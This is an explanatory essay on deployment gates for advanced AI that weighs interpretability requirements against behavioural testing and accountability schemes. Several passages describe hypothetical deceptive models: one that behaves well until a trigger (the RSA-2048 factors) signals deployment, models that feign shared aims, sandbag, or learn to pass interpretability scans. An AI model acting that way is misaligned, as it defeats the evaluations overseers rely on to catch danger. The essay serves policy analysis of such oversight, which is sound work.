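# Deployment Gates for Advanced AI: Interpretability Requirements and the Alternatives

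## What a deployment gate is and what it can test

A deployment gate is a rule that forbids a developer from releasing an AI system, or putting it to a given use, until the system passes a stated check. Governments have long had such gates for new medicines and pesticides. Interest in one for AI comes largely from the fact that developers train the most capable systems on large amounts of data, and can finish training without knowing everything a system can do or why it does it.

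People who want such a gate disagree about what it should check. Some would inspect the model's internal workings, which makes the rule an interpretability gate. Others would use behavioural evaluation, testing what the model does on chosen inputs, and hold the developer answerable for the results. A third group focuses less on the model than on its surroundings, and would restrict the channels it can act through or the loops it runs in.

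### The five parts of a gate

Two laws could both demand "safety testing before release" and have opposite effects, because the phrase leaves most of the rule open. A working gate has to settle five things:

1. which systems it covers;
2. at what stage it applies, for instance before use inside the company or before public release;
3. what evidence the developer has to produce;
4. what counts as passing, and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive (the burden of proof);
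5. who decides, and what follows from a refusal or a breach.

A gate's outcome can depend entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an inspection tool can rate a model safe, dangerous or unclear, and it mostly returns "unclear". That result proves neither safety nor danger, so the gate would block nearly every model if the developer had to prove safety, and almost none if a regulator had to prove danger. Putting the burden on the developer reduces false passes, which let dangerous models through, but increases false blocks, which stop safe ones.

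### Drug approval, part by part

The most familiar gate outside AI is probably drug approval in the United States, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The FDA's *How Drugs are Developed and Approved* describes an exception for over-the-counter products that follow a monograph, a document listing acceptable ingredients and doses. These products may go on sale without prior approval.

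The FDA's gate applies at several stages. Before the first human trial, a company must submit its animal and laboratory results, manufacturing information and a trial plan. It may begin the trial 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which can also stop a trial already under way. The FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* describes this early application as a request for a legal exemption, because the company has to ship an unapproved drug across state lines to the doctors who will test it. The company applies to sell the drug after the trials. Some drugs for serious illnesses receive accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory reading that tends to predict benefit. The maker must then run further trials, and the FDA may withdraw approval if they fail.

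The most important evidence about a drug is what happened to the people who took it. The FDA used to expect two well-designed trials in most cases. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), two senior FDA officials, announced that one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence would now normally be enough. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

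To be approved, a drug must have benefits that outweigh its known and potential risks for the patients who will take it. The acceptable level of risk depends on the illness. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency may accept risks in a drug for a life-threatening disease with no other therapy that it would refuse elsewhere. The 1938 act required evidence only of safety, and Congress added effectiveness in 1962. The company must provide this evidence, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists insufficient information about safety among the grounds for refusal.

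The company tests the drug, the FDA's physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists review the data, and a director signs the decision. The applicant can appeal an unfavorable decision to a federal court within sixty days, but the court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. If a drug already on sale poses an imminent hazard, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval immediately.

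Drug approval depends less on knowing how the drug works than a newcomer might expect. The statute requires an application to include test reports, ingredients, composition, manufacturing methods, samples and labelling, but it does not separately require an explanation of the drug's action. Companies do study that action in the laboratory, and for anti-infective drugs they usually describe its biochemical basis. Prasad and Makary list "mechanistic science" among the things that can confirm a single trial, along with animal models, data from related drugs or a second trial. The agency has recently given mechanism more weight for rare diseases. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism framework" for therapies made for individual patients. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarized the guidance in *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*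 (2026). An interpretability gate for AI would go much further by making knowledge of the mechanism a condition of release for the systems it covers.

### When deployment begins

Drugs suit a staged gate partly because the stages have clear starting points, such as the first human dose and the first sale, and the product stays the same between them. FDA chemists check that a compound is stable and reproducible, because otherwise nobody could be sure what the trial patients had taken. With AI systems, the stages can be hard to tell apart and the product can change between them.

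OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a system it trained to play the video game Dota 2, before training had ended. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run that lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The system learned from simulated games, 80 per cent of them against its current self and the rest against older versions. During the run, OpenAI also matched it against amateurs, professional players and professional teams, and on 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions by two games to none. From 18 to 21 April the public could play against it over the internet, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, counting those that the human side abandoned.

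OpenAI could be said to have deployed its game-playing system at the first game against a person, at the championship match, or at the public opening, and even the public opening came before training ended. A regulator would probably choose 18 April, when outsiders began to use the system in earnest. Someone worried about what a more dangerous one might do would choose the earlier moment when the system's outputs could first affect anything outside the simulation. The choice matters little for a game-playing program, but for a system able to do serious damage, it would determine whether the check came in time.

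The public games also show that evidence can come after release. OpenAI held them to test whether unusual play could exploit the system consistently. In all, 29 teams beat it in a total of 42 games, evidence that two games against one champion team could not have provided.

Over those ten months, the game and OpenAI's own code kept changing, so about every two weeks the team altered the model with a technique it called surgery, which transfers learned skill to a network of a different shape. It did this more than twenty times, and it moved the system to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match. A check in December would therefore have examined a different network from the one the public encountered in April.

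Developers now often use a model internally between training and public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first. The internal version may differ considerably from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer's system would have, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. They argue that rules borrowed from product law fit internal deployment badly because those rules assume that development ends before deployment begins and impose duties at market entry.

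Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the usual definition of internal deployment is too narrow, since a model can be on public sale and still do sensitive work inside the company. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, such as doing AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Two of their examples show how building and using models now overlap. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions, and Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later part of the model's development. A gate at public release would apply to a model like Mythos only after the company had been using it for some time.

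### What there is to see inside a model

A gate at any stage might require evidence from inside the model, and what an inspector can find there depends on how the system was built. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) starts with two systems that are easy to interpret. An older kind of autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote, such as "if the nose drops, lift it", so anyone can look back and find the rule that applied. A linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling learns from data, but it has only two main numbers, one that multiplies age and one that multiplies schooling. If the number for age is much larger, age has more influence on the prediction.

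A deep neural network has no numbers with such plain meanings. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic that depends on adjustable values called parameters. OpenAI Five had about 159 million of them, and many later systems have far more. Engineers write the training procedure and the measure of success, but they don't choose the parameter values, which are learned from data. The procedure measures how well the network does on some examples (for a language model, how well it predicts the next piece of a text), shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the result, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

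ARI's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), a primer from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contrasts this with WordNet, a 1995 database in which people recorded by hand such facts as that "car" and "automobile" are synonyms or that a dog is a kind of animal. A language model learns more associations from trillions of words than anyone could write out, which is why it is so capable and why its workings are undocumented. Rudner and Toner object to the common phrase "black box" because researchers can read every parameter and understand the arithmetic. But researchers lack a way to connect those millions or billions of numbers to ideas that people use, so they can't explain, for example, why a network mistook a cat for a dog.

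Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to make that connection by working out what a network's internal parts do and how they produce its outputs. One common method uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to split the mixed signals inside a model into simpler components. Researchers then label each component according to the texts that activate it. At Anthropic, researchers found a component that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across different phrasings, indirect descriptions and languages. When they boosted it, the model began to talk about the bridge whatever the prompt. This is evidence that the component helps cause the behaviour, whereas the labelling alone showed only a correlation. The larger aim is to trace how components combine, for example how a vision model gets from wheels, windows and a metal body to "car".

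A looser approach, which ARI calls representation interpretability, compares a model's internal states on contrasting sentences, such as a sarcastic remark and sincere praise, and treats the difference as a rough marker of the trait that distinguishes them. It doesn't explain the steps that lead to an output. An interpretability gate could use either kind of evidence, though how far either can be trusted is disputed.

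Disclosure means publishing documents about a model or a company's safety practices. It is separate from interpretability, although the word "transparency" often covers both. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how long their internal models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and which uses the company prohibits. A company could report all of this truthfully without understanding how its model works, or have excellent interpretability tools and publish none of its findings.

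After-the-fact explanations cover single decisions that a model has already made, whereas a deployment gate has to deal with decisions the model has yet to make, some of them in situations that no tester thought of. Rudner and Toner observe that many institutions rest on a right to ask for reasons, as when a bank customer wants to know why her credit limit is low. For image classifiers, a popular kind of explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that counted most. Such a map might show that a classifier recognized a German Shepherd by its muzzle, or a sailboat partly by the sea around it. Rudner and Toner note that it does not help an observer see what might have led to a different outcome.

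### Rules about knowledge and rules about limits

Behavioural tests and internal inspection both help meet rules about what someone must know about a model before using it. Other rules limit what the model may do. Drug regulation uses both kinds of rule, since the FDA can approve a drug on favourable evidence and still restrict its distribution where safe use depends on that. Charnock and colleagues give examples of uses that an AI company might prohibit internally, such as letting a model put code into production on its own, change its own parameters or access the chip clusters needed for training runs. A company can enforce bans like these without knowing what happens inside the model.

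Rules about limits mostly concern actuators and feedback loops. An actuator is any channel through which a system's output changes the world. Write access to a company's codebase is an actuator because it lets a model's text become running software. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs become inputs to its later action, training or redesign. OpenAI Five was trained this way. The current network played games against itself and its older versions, and other machines used the records of those games to adjust its parameters. After every 32 adjustments, those machines issued a new version, which the game-playing machines used for the next games. A limit on a loop like this might require a person to approve each new version before it takes over, or cap the number of rounds. Neither limit would depend on knowing what the network had learned.

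## The case for requiring interpretability before deployment

The main reason to want an interpretability gate is the worry that a system could behave well in every test its developers run and badly after release. If that can happen, good test results are weak evidence of safety, and the obvious other place to look is inside the model. Someone can accept this argument without supporting a legal requirement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of looking inside models, argued in 2025 against making it compulsory.

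### Filan's argument

Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student, set out the reasoning step by step in 2020. He wanted developers to understand the systems they had already built, and hoped this would keep dangerous ones out of use. Developers would need to determine whether a system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. Filan did not favour any particular plan for building a safe system. He used the term "mechanistic transparency" for what most researchers now call mechanistic interpretability. *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) records an earlier post of his on the subject. It was published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley.

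The argument starts from the limits of training. Developers train a system on situations they can collect or simulate, but some jobs, such as chief executive of Amazon, involve situations too complicated for that. Releasing the system also changes the world around it, because people learn from its predictions or try to exploit it, and its own actions affect which situations it meets next.

Some gaps would remain however good the simulation became. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes, that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody in 2020 could find the two primes, though someone eventually will, so training data from that time could not contain them. Anyone who has the primes can check them by multiplying. A system that had learned goals of its own could therefore behave well until it saw the primes, take them as proof that training was over,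 and then behave differently. No test that developers could run before the primes were found would reveal the change.

Filan considered whether developers could instead start with weak systems and fix each problem before building anything stronger, and he rejected this approach. However gradual the process, at some point a system of a given power works in a given field for the first time, and the problems it causes may jump suddenly instead of growing in step with its power. He thought it plausible that systems slightly smarter than humanity would be far more problematic than systems slightly less smart. Developers would then need zero-shot analysis, which means judging the danger before the system has any chance to do harm.

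Zero-shot analysis limits what can serve as evidence. Some definitions of a dangerous property depend on what a system does once it is running, when it may already be a threat. Others depend on what an observer believes or wants, which is hard to measure. Filan concluded that developers need structural definitions, which refer to facts that are easy to obtain before the system runs. As an example of an unsuitable definition, he cited a published one that counts a system as an agent if people cannot usefully predict it from its mechanism but can predict it by assuming that it pursues some objective nearly as well as possible. Applying that definition requires both an observer and a running system.

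Filan used temperature as his example of a concept that has made the transition. Physicists can define it through entropy, which on some accounts depends on what an observer knows, or as the reading on a thermometer, and the two definitions agree for almost all systems. Filan wanted something like a thermometer for agency, beliefs and preferences. That would take theoretical work on what agents look like and tools for finding those structures in a network. He also wanted the tools to be trusted algorithms, so a machine-learning system could do the inspecting only if someone had already inspected and verified it.

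Filan connected understanding to safety by assuming that developers who can easily check whether a release would be disastrous will do so, and will hold the system back if it would be. He reasoned that catastrophes are bad for most people, and he set aside research groups that intend harm. If the assumption holds, no law is needed, and the task is to make the check reliable and cheap. The assumption looks much weaker, and a legal gate would matter most, when the check is slow or expensive, because a company with rivals close behind then has a reason to skip it.

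In the discussion of Filan's post, Rohin Shah, lead author of the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, objected that understanding a large network mechanistically would probably cost far more than training it. He thought the research could still help in other ways, such as supporting a law against building systems above some amount of computing power unless their developers understood them mechanistically, because cheaper tools would make that law easier to accept. Filan answered that if the tools barely worked or cost a great deal, the law would compare badly with other ways of preventing powerful systems.

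Filan acknowledged that his proposal might fail. It might be impossible to extract the information developers need from a typical network in a reasonable time, and nobody had a satisfactory computational definition of "belief" or "optimisation". He imagined tools that output "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", but said he had not thought much about how often they would output "don't know".

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) have since made the point about testing more technically in *You Are What You Eat*. They note that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so may behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing cannot give enough assurance about a widely deployed, generally intelligent system.

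### Models that might deceive their testers

Much of Filan's argument applies even to a system with no tendency to deceive, since any system can meet a situation that its training did not cover. The case for looking inside a model is stronger if it might actively mislead its testers. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) distinguishes testing what a model can do from testing whether it shares its developers' aims. Hubinger thought behavioural evaluation could handle the first, because if a model hides an ability, its developers can train it on the relevant task, and the training will push it to perform. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already scores perfectly, so training does not push it to stop pretending. Hubinger later returned to this distinction in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023).

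Testers looking for deception therefore face a model that may be very capable and is trying to avoid detection. Hubinger suspected that detecting deception could be harder than training an honest model. He also worried that passing an outside audit based only on behaviour might become the accepted meaning of "safe", leaving companies little reason to address deception.

Hubinger proposed requiring a company to show that it understood what sort of model it had produced and why. The requirement would get stricter as continued behavioural tests showed the model to be more capable. He explicitly did not want to tie the standard to mechanistic interpretability, which he saw as one of several ways to gain that understanding. His proposal is similar to an interpretability gate, but a company could in principle pass it with a good account of how its training procedure shapes models.

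Hubinger's main problem was that nobody knew how a company could prove such understanding, and he found fault with each candidate test:

- Causal scrubbing checks an explanation of a model by replacing the internal signals that the explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the behaviour survives. An empty explanation would pass, since a developer could simply assert that every part of the model matters for everything.
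- A developer could try to predict how its model will behave on new tasks. It might succeed by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one.
- In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team has to find it. This measures how good the tools are, and leaves open whether anyone understands the particular model awaiting release.

In a follow-up comment, he suggested a weaker standard that would require companies to explain, after each failure, exactly why it happened. That would be a demanding test of understanding, and it could work as long as every failure was recoverable.

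### Amodei's brain scan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compared questioning a possibly deceptive model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. He also thought the danger was hard to establish because people didn't understand how models work. Experiments had shown models lying under somewhat artificial conditions, but he knew of no solid real-world evidence of a model deceiving people to gain power. He expected interpretability to be the most likely way to find such evidence if it existed.

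His long-term aim was a "brain scan" of a finished model that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users get around safeguards, and the model's broader cognitive strengths and flaws. Developers would use it as a doctor uses an MRI, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4, one of the higher tiers in its safety policy.

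In a footnote to the essay, Amodei likened interpretability to a test set, the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so that they can measure performance fairly. Training might teach a model to look safe, and a scan used as a deployment gate can catch this only if training has not also taught the model to look safe on the scan. He therefore advised being very hesitant to train production models directly on interpretability results. He also advised against using the scan too many times to guide changes during one production run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into training.

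That advice limits a benefit that other advocates have claimed. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, wanted to use it before deployment as a "mulligan", golf's word for a second shot without penalty. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which another researcher wrote after long exchanges with him, explains that a developer who finds that a model has learned something dangerous can discard it and try again, provided the model is not actively deceiving the tools. If Amodei is right about leakage, a gate that allowed unlimited resubmissions would gradually train models to pass the scan, so a regulator might have to cap the attempts or keep some of its methods secret.

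Amodei nonetheless opposed any legal requirement to run such scans, "at least at this stage", because he wrote that the practice was so undeveloped that it was not clear what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and outsiders could see which ones behaved responsibly. He also supported export controls on chips to China, partly because a lead of a year or two might give interpretability time to mature before the most powerful systems arrived.

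His reason for opposing a mandate was practical and could stop applying. In the same essay, he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how very powerful systems work, and he expected a reliable scan within five to ten years. His argument would not count against a mandate once a regulator could define a passing scan. Under a disclosure rule, however, a company could report that it had done no interpretability work and still release its model the next day.

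Amodei went much further on deployment gates in general in 2026. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), an essay about how slowly political institutions move compared with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems* (2026) reported that he called for mandatory third-party audits of the most advanced systems and for government power to shut them down if the audits found unacceptable risks. He compared this to grounding unsafe aircraft. Such a requirement could become an interpretability gate if the audit standard demanded evidence from inside the model, but would otherwise remain a behavioural one.

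### A certificate for the United Kingdom

The most literal plan for an interpretability gate is an unsigned one-page proposal for the United Kingdom. It objects that people in the UK can use foreign AI systems online that haven't met any British safety standard. It identifies interpretability as the central gap, because without it dangerous abilities or deception may go unnoticed. Providers would need an "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate to offer sufficiently risky systems to UK users. Parliament would create the rule in a short act and leave the detail to secondary legislation.

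The threshold would follow the European Union's category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Systems would also have to supply extra evidence if they start tasks on their own, modify themselves, launch or delegate to other agents, or carry goals over from one task to another. The certificate has five elements:

- evidence of causal control over the parts of the model that matter to risk, which would presumably mean showing that a change to such a part alters the model's behaviour as predicted;
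- checks for deception, including tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly to hide an ability;
- evidence about how the model behaves when conditions shift away from those of its training;
- protection against gaming, such as secret tests that change over time and attacks by several independent teams;
- access for examiners to read the model's parameters inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment.

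Only the first and last of these clearly concern the model's internal workings. An examiner could carry out much of the rest by giving the model inputs and watching what it does. The certificate would therefore mix internal and behavioural evidence despite its name, which may make it more workable than a pure interpretability test.

The burden of proof falls entirely on the developer. Incomplete, unreliable or easily gamed evidence would lead to refusal, and the provider would then have to block UK users or offer them only a model weak enough to fall outside the rule. If it ignored the refusal, the authorities could order app stores, marketplaces for AI services, payment companies and search engines to stop supporting the product. As a last resort, they could order internet providers to cut off access. To calm fears of wider internet censorship, the plan excludes any power over lawful content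 or ordinary services, keeps the audits confidential and calls for a review after three years.

Its author hoped for influence well beyond Britain, reasoning that the UK and EU markets together are as large as the American one and that companies would meet the standard to keep selling in them. The pressure on companies would be much weaker if the EU did not recognise the certificate.

The page does not specify a passing standard. An examiner could not require control over "high-risk components" until someone had identified those components in a particular model. Amodei's 2025 objection, that nobody could say what such a law should ask for, applies fully here. Because missing evidence means refusal, immature tools would cause systems to be wrongly blocked, possibly every system above the threshold. Supporters could answer that this is the right outcome for systems nobody understands. The rule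 applies only when a provider offers a system to UK users, so a company could deploy the same model internally without a certificate.

No public proposal from 2026 appears to go further in making interpretability itself the condition of release. The Secure AI Act, a US Senate bill, would require developers of the most advanced models to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before launch. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the bill does not make release depend on government approval or require developers to fix anything. OpenAI has also proposed a framework for governing advanced AI to policymakers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework covers legal preemption in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or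 the institutions that would do the assessing. An interpretability gate would need those less developed parts most.

### Building it in, or paying more for it

Several proposals ask for interpretability without forbidding releases that lack it. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to treat interpretability as a design constraint from the beginning. Developers would build a model from separable modules, keep its internal activity sparse, limit how many unrelated concepts any one unit represents, and make it possible to alter one part without disturbing others. The model would also need "audit hooks" that write tamper-proof records of its internal states, and a way to trace where its internal representations came from.

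Private bodies would enforce the requirement. Auditors could trace an output back through the parts of the model that produced it, and certifiers could repeat the same intervention tests on each new version to check that its circuits still worked as before. Insurers might base their terms on how robust the safety-critical circuits were, and buyers could require traceability in their contracts. A company that refused to comply could still release its model, but it might struggle to insure it or to sell it for high-stakes uses.

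Sengupta and colleagues say in one place that the constraints trade off against raw capacity, and in another that a model designed this way may lose no capability. They also acknowledge that the tooling, training and institutions do not yet exist at the necessary scale, and that auditors could accept compelling but false explanations.

Government purchasing rules are a milder option. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* (2025) recommends that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems, especially for high-stakes and national security work. Agencies would count poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. For example, if one system costs $10 million and officials value the risk of not understanding it at $2 million, they would choose a more interpretable rival priced at $11 million. The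 policy would place no obligation on developers who never sell to the government.

The $2 million figure is hard to determine. The memo concedes that its preference needs a ranking of interpretability efforts, which would be hard to define at present. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could begin developing benchmarks. It also recommends public funding for the research and agreements under which companies and interpretability specialists would probe government systems for weaknesses.

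*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that leading companies be required to publish small models that correspond to their large proprietary ones, so that outside researchers have something to study while the large models stay closed. The rule's value depends on whether safety and interpretability methods that work on the small model reliably transfer to the large one, and the paper cites experiments in which they did. But showing that a method transfers is not the same as inspecting the large model, so the rule could speed up research but could not certify a release.

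### Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, favors using transparent models wherever they are adequate, which avoids the problem of inspecting opaque ones. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright* (2023), a statement for a US Senate forum, she wrote that very complex models help with raw data such as images, speech and text. They usually don't help with tabular data, the kind kept in spreadsheets, particularly when the outcome is uncertain, such as whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. For such problems, she argued, a model small enough to fit on an index card can be as accurate as a deep neural network.

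Rudin's main example is 2HELPS2B, which her laboratory developed with neurologists to predict seizures in critically ill patients. Doctors add up points for features they see in a patient's brain recordings, then look up the total in a table of risks. She says it is as accurate as any opaque model that anyone could build from the same data. She also cites a 2018 competition to predict loan defaults. Its organisers asked for an opaque model plus an explanation because they did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible. Later algorithms produced an interpretable model that matched deep learning on the same data.

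Rudin distrusts explanations added to an opaque model afterwards because they often misrepresent what the model is doing. She would prefer to ban opaque models from decisions with serious consequences for a person, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. Developers would have to look seriously for one first. The rule would cover at least bail and parole, home loans and many health care decisions, with exceptions where a model is always right or people can easily check its answer.

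This is the most practical of the requirements, since a regulator can compare the accuracy of two models without understanding how the opaque one works. It would do little about the systems that worry Filan and Amodei. Rudin lists language generation among the fields that benefit from extreme complexity, so under her rule a chatbot could stay on sale until someone built an interpretable one that worked as well. The same chatbot could not be used to decide who gets bail, because by her account a set of rules short enough to fit on an index card can do that job.

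## The case for gating on tested behaviour and accountability

Rudin's rule would keep opaque models out of certain uses. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, also want permission granted for a use, not for a model, but they would let an opaque system pass. They accept that evidence from inside a model matters to deployment decisions, but they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive condition. An opaque system may be safe where somebody can check each output independently, as with a mathematical proof. A system that its developers understand completely may still be unfit for use if nobody tracks how it performs after release or answers for its mistakes.

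Their first reason is that a model's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' productivity and the quality of their work on many tasks. But on one complex managerial problem, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who didn't. A general approval would have allowed the model to be used on both kinds of task, while a ban would have given up the gains.

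Their second reason is that societies already authorize experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon qualifies by passing examinations and practising under supervision. Afterwards, patients can sue her and a licensing body can withdraw her right to operate. Her examiners may ask her to explain how a disease works, but they do not ask her to explain the neural process behind each of her judgments.

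Shen (2022) had already defended a stronger claim in *Trust in AI*, that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and that seeing inside it is neither. Shen defines trust through a contract, which states the tasks a model must do, the inputs it must handle and what counts as success. Anyone who can run the model on those inputs can measure whether it meets the contract. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Reading a complicated system's internals without running it would be weaker evidence, which is why programmers test long programs instead of trusting their reading of the code.

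This argument depends on having the right inputs. Shen acknowledges that these are sometimes unavailable before deployment, that evaluators must then infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, and that interpretability can help when the contract is vague. Filan's system waits for the factors of RSA-2048, an input that nobody could supply in a test. Shen also treats AI as a deterministic tool without motives, which always gives the same output for the same input. But a deterministic system can still behave differently in tests and in use if it can tell the two kinds of input apart.

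### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues call their alternative calibrated verification. It relies on three classes of verifier:

- Formal verifiers, such as proof-checking software or the rules of a game, give a decisive answer, but only within a formally specified system.
- Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials and crash statistics, give a probable answer from observation. Software test suites belong here too, because they never cover every case.
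- Social-normative verifiers are institutional checks on decisions that affect people's rights or opportunities, for example an appeal against a refused loan.

Internal inspection can provide evidence for any of these, alongside behavioural tests, independent review, and the views of experts and affected people. A field with no plausible verifier fails the gate. A named person could still use the system for advice in that field, but it would not be allowed to make consequential decisions on its own.

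The gate itself is Verification Coverage, a profile of six parts:

- Domain Coverage is the extent to which real use stays within the authorized purpose, which a deployer might estimate from the share of queries inside the declared scope.
- Verifier Strength covers whether someone can check the outputs, and whether the checking still works as the model's ability approaches the checker's.
- Monitoring Maturity requires a statistically valid plan for detecting failures and drift after release.
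- Accountability Clarity requires the deployment record to name a responsible party.
- Contestability means that affected people can obtain reasons and appeal, with response times and outcomes on record.
- Revocation Readiness means that the deployer has fixed in advance what would trigger withdrawal, who would decide and how quickly they would act.

Each part gets a 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and a 0 otherwise. If v₁ to v₆ are the six values, the rule is

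VC_min = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆),

and a result of 0 withholds authorization.

Suppose a hospital wants to use software that flags scans for urgent attention. It would use the software only for that purpose, radiologists would check the flags, and staff would track missed cases. The hospital has named a responsible director, and patients could ask for a second reading. But nobody has decided what error rate would make the hospital switch the software off. The profile is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The average is 5/6, or about 0.83, but the minimum is 0, so the hospital may not proceed. A regulator who gave revocation a weight of only 0.05 would get a weighted average of 0.95. Konrad and colleagues allow such averages only as a supplement to the full profile, because an average can hide the missing part. The hospital could write a withdrawal procedure and apply again. Even a minimum of 1 would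 only permit the responsible institution to consider the deployment, and it could still refuse.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) also proposes authorizing deployments instead of models. The paper's score has five dimensions (risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability), and the paper argues that insurers cannot price the risk of AI systems without such a gate.

Konrad and colleagues checked the existing rules around AI in five fields for each of their six parts. They rated a part "high" if law or routine practice supplies it, "medium" if it exists partially or unevenly, and "low" if it is thin or hard to use.

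| Field | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

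Criminal justice has the worst record. American courts have used COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Later research found its predictions no more accurate than those of a simple model with two features.

Every field has at least one low rating, so none would pass if low counts as 0. Konrad and colleagues draw that conclusion for medicine. A 2024 review found a prospective plan for surveillance after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices, and Konrad and colleagues say a gap like that would block authorization. The rule is therefore strict, and it would presumably stop some devices that work well. But people know how to supply the missing parts, for example by commissioning a surveillance study, whereas nobody yet knows how to certify an account of a large model's internal workings for an interpretability gate.

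The yes/no values hide some judgment. Domain Coverage is naturally a fraction, so someone has to decide what share of in-scope queries is enough. That decision is hardest for a general assistant, whose users choose the task. Konrad and colleagues answer that general training does not give a general right to deploy. In their scheme, whoever builds the model into a consequential process becomes the "deployer of record" and has to meet the six requirements for that process. They apply the same rule to models that anyone can download, though they admit enforcement would be harder.

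### Systems that nobody designed

Konrad and colleagues leave room for evidence from inside a model, but other critics doubt that such evidence will ever be good enough to rely on heavily. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, compares large models to the weather, living things and the human mind, which all have enormous numbers of weakly interacting parts and overall behaviour that is hard to trace to any single part. Meteorologists do not forecast by tracking each molecule, and the commentary predicts that attempts to explain a model neuron by neuron will likewise fail.

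The commentary also argues that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. The explanation is likely to omit the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are. As support, the commentary lists methods that looked promising and then disappointed. In one case, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset.

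Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He regards neural networks as emergent orders, a term he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of markets. They result from human action, but nobody designed how they work. Training searches a vast space for whatever succeeds, whether or not people can follow it. Ball also draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to carry out all the steps. If Wolfram is right about neural networks, forcing them to be understandable would make them less powerful. Ball concludes that regulations expecting perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well".

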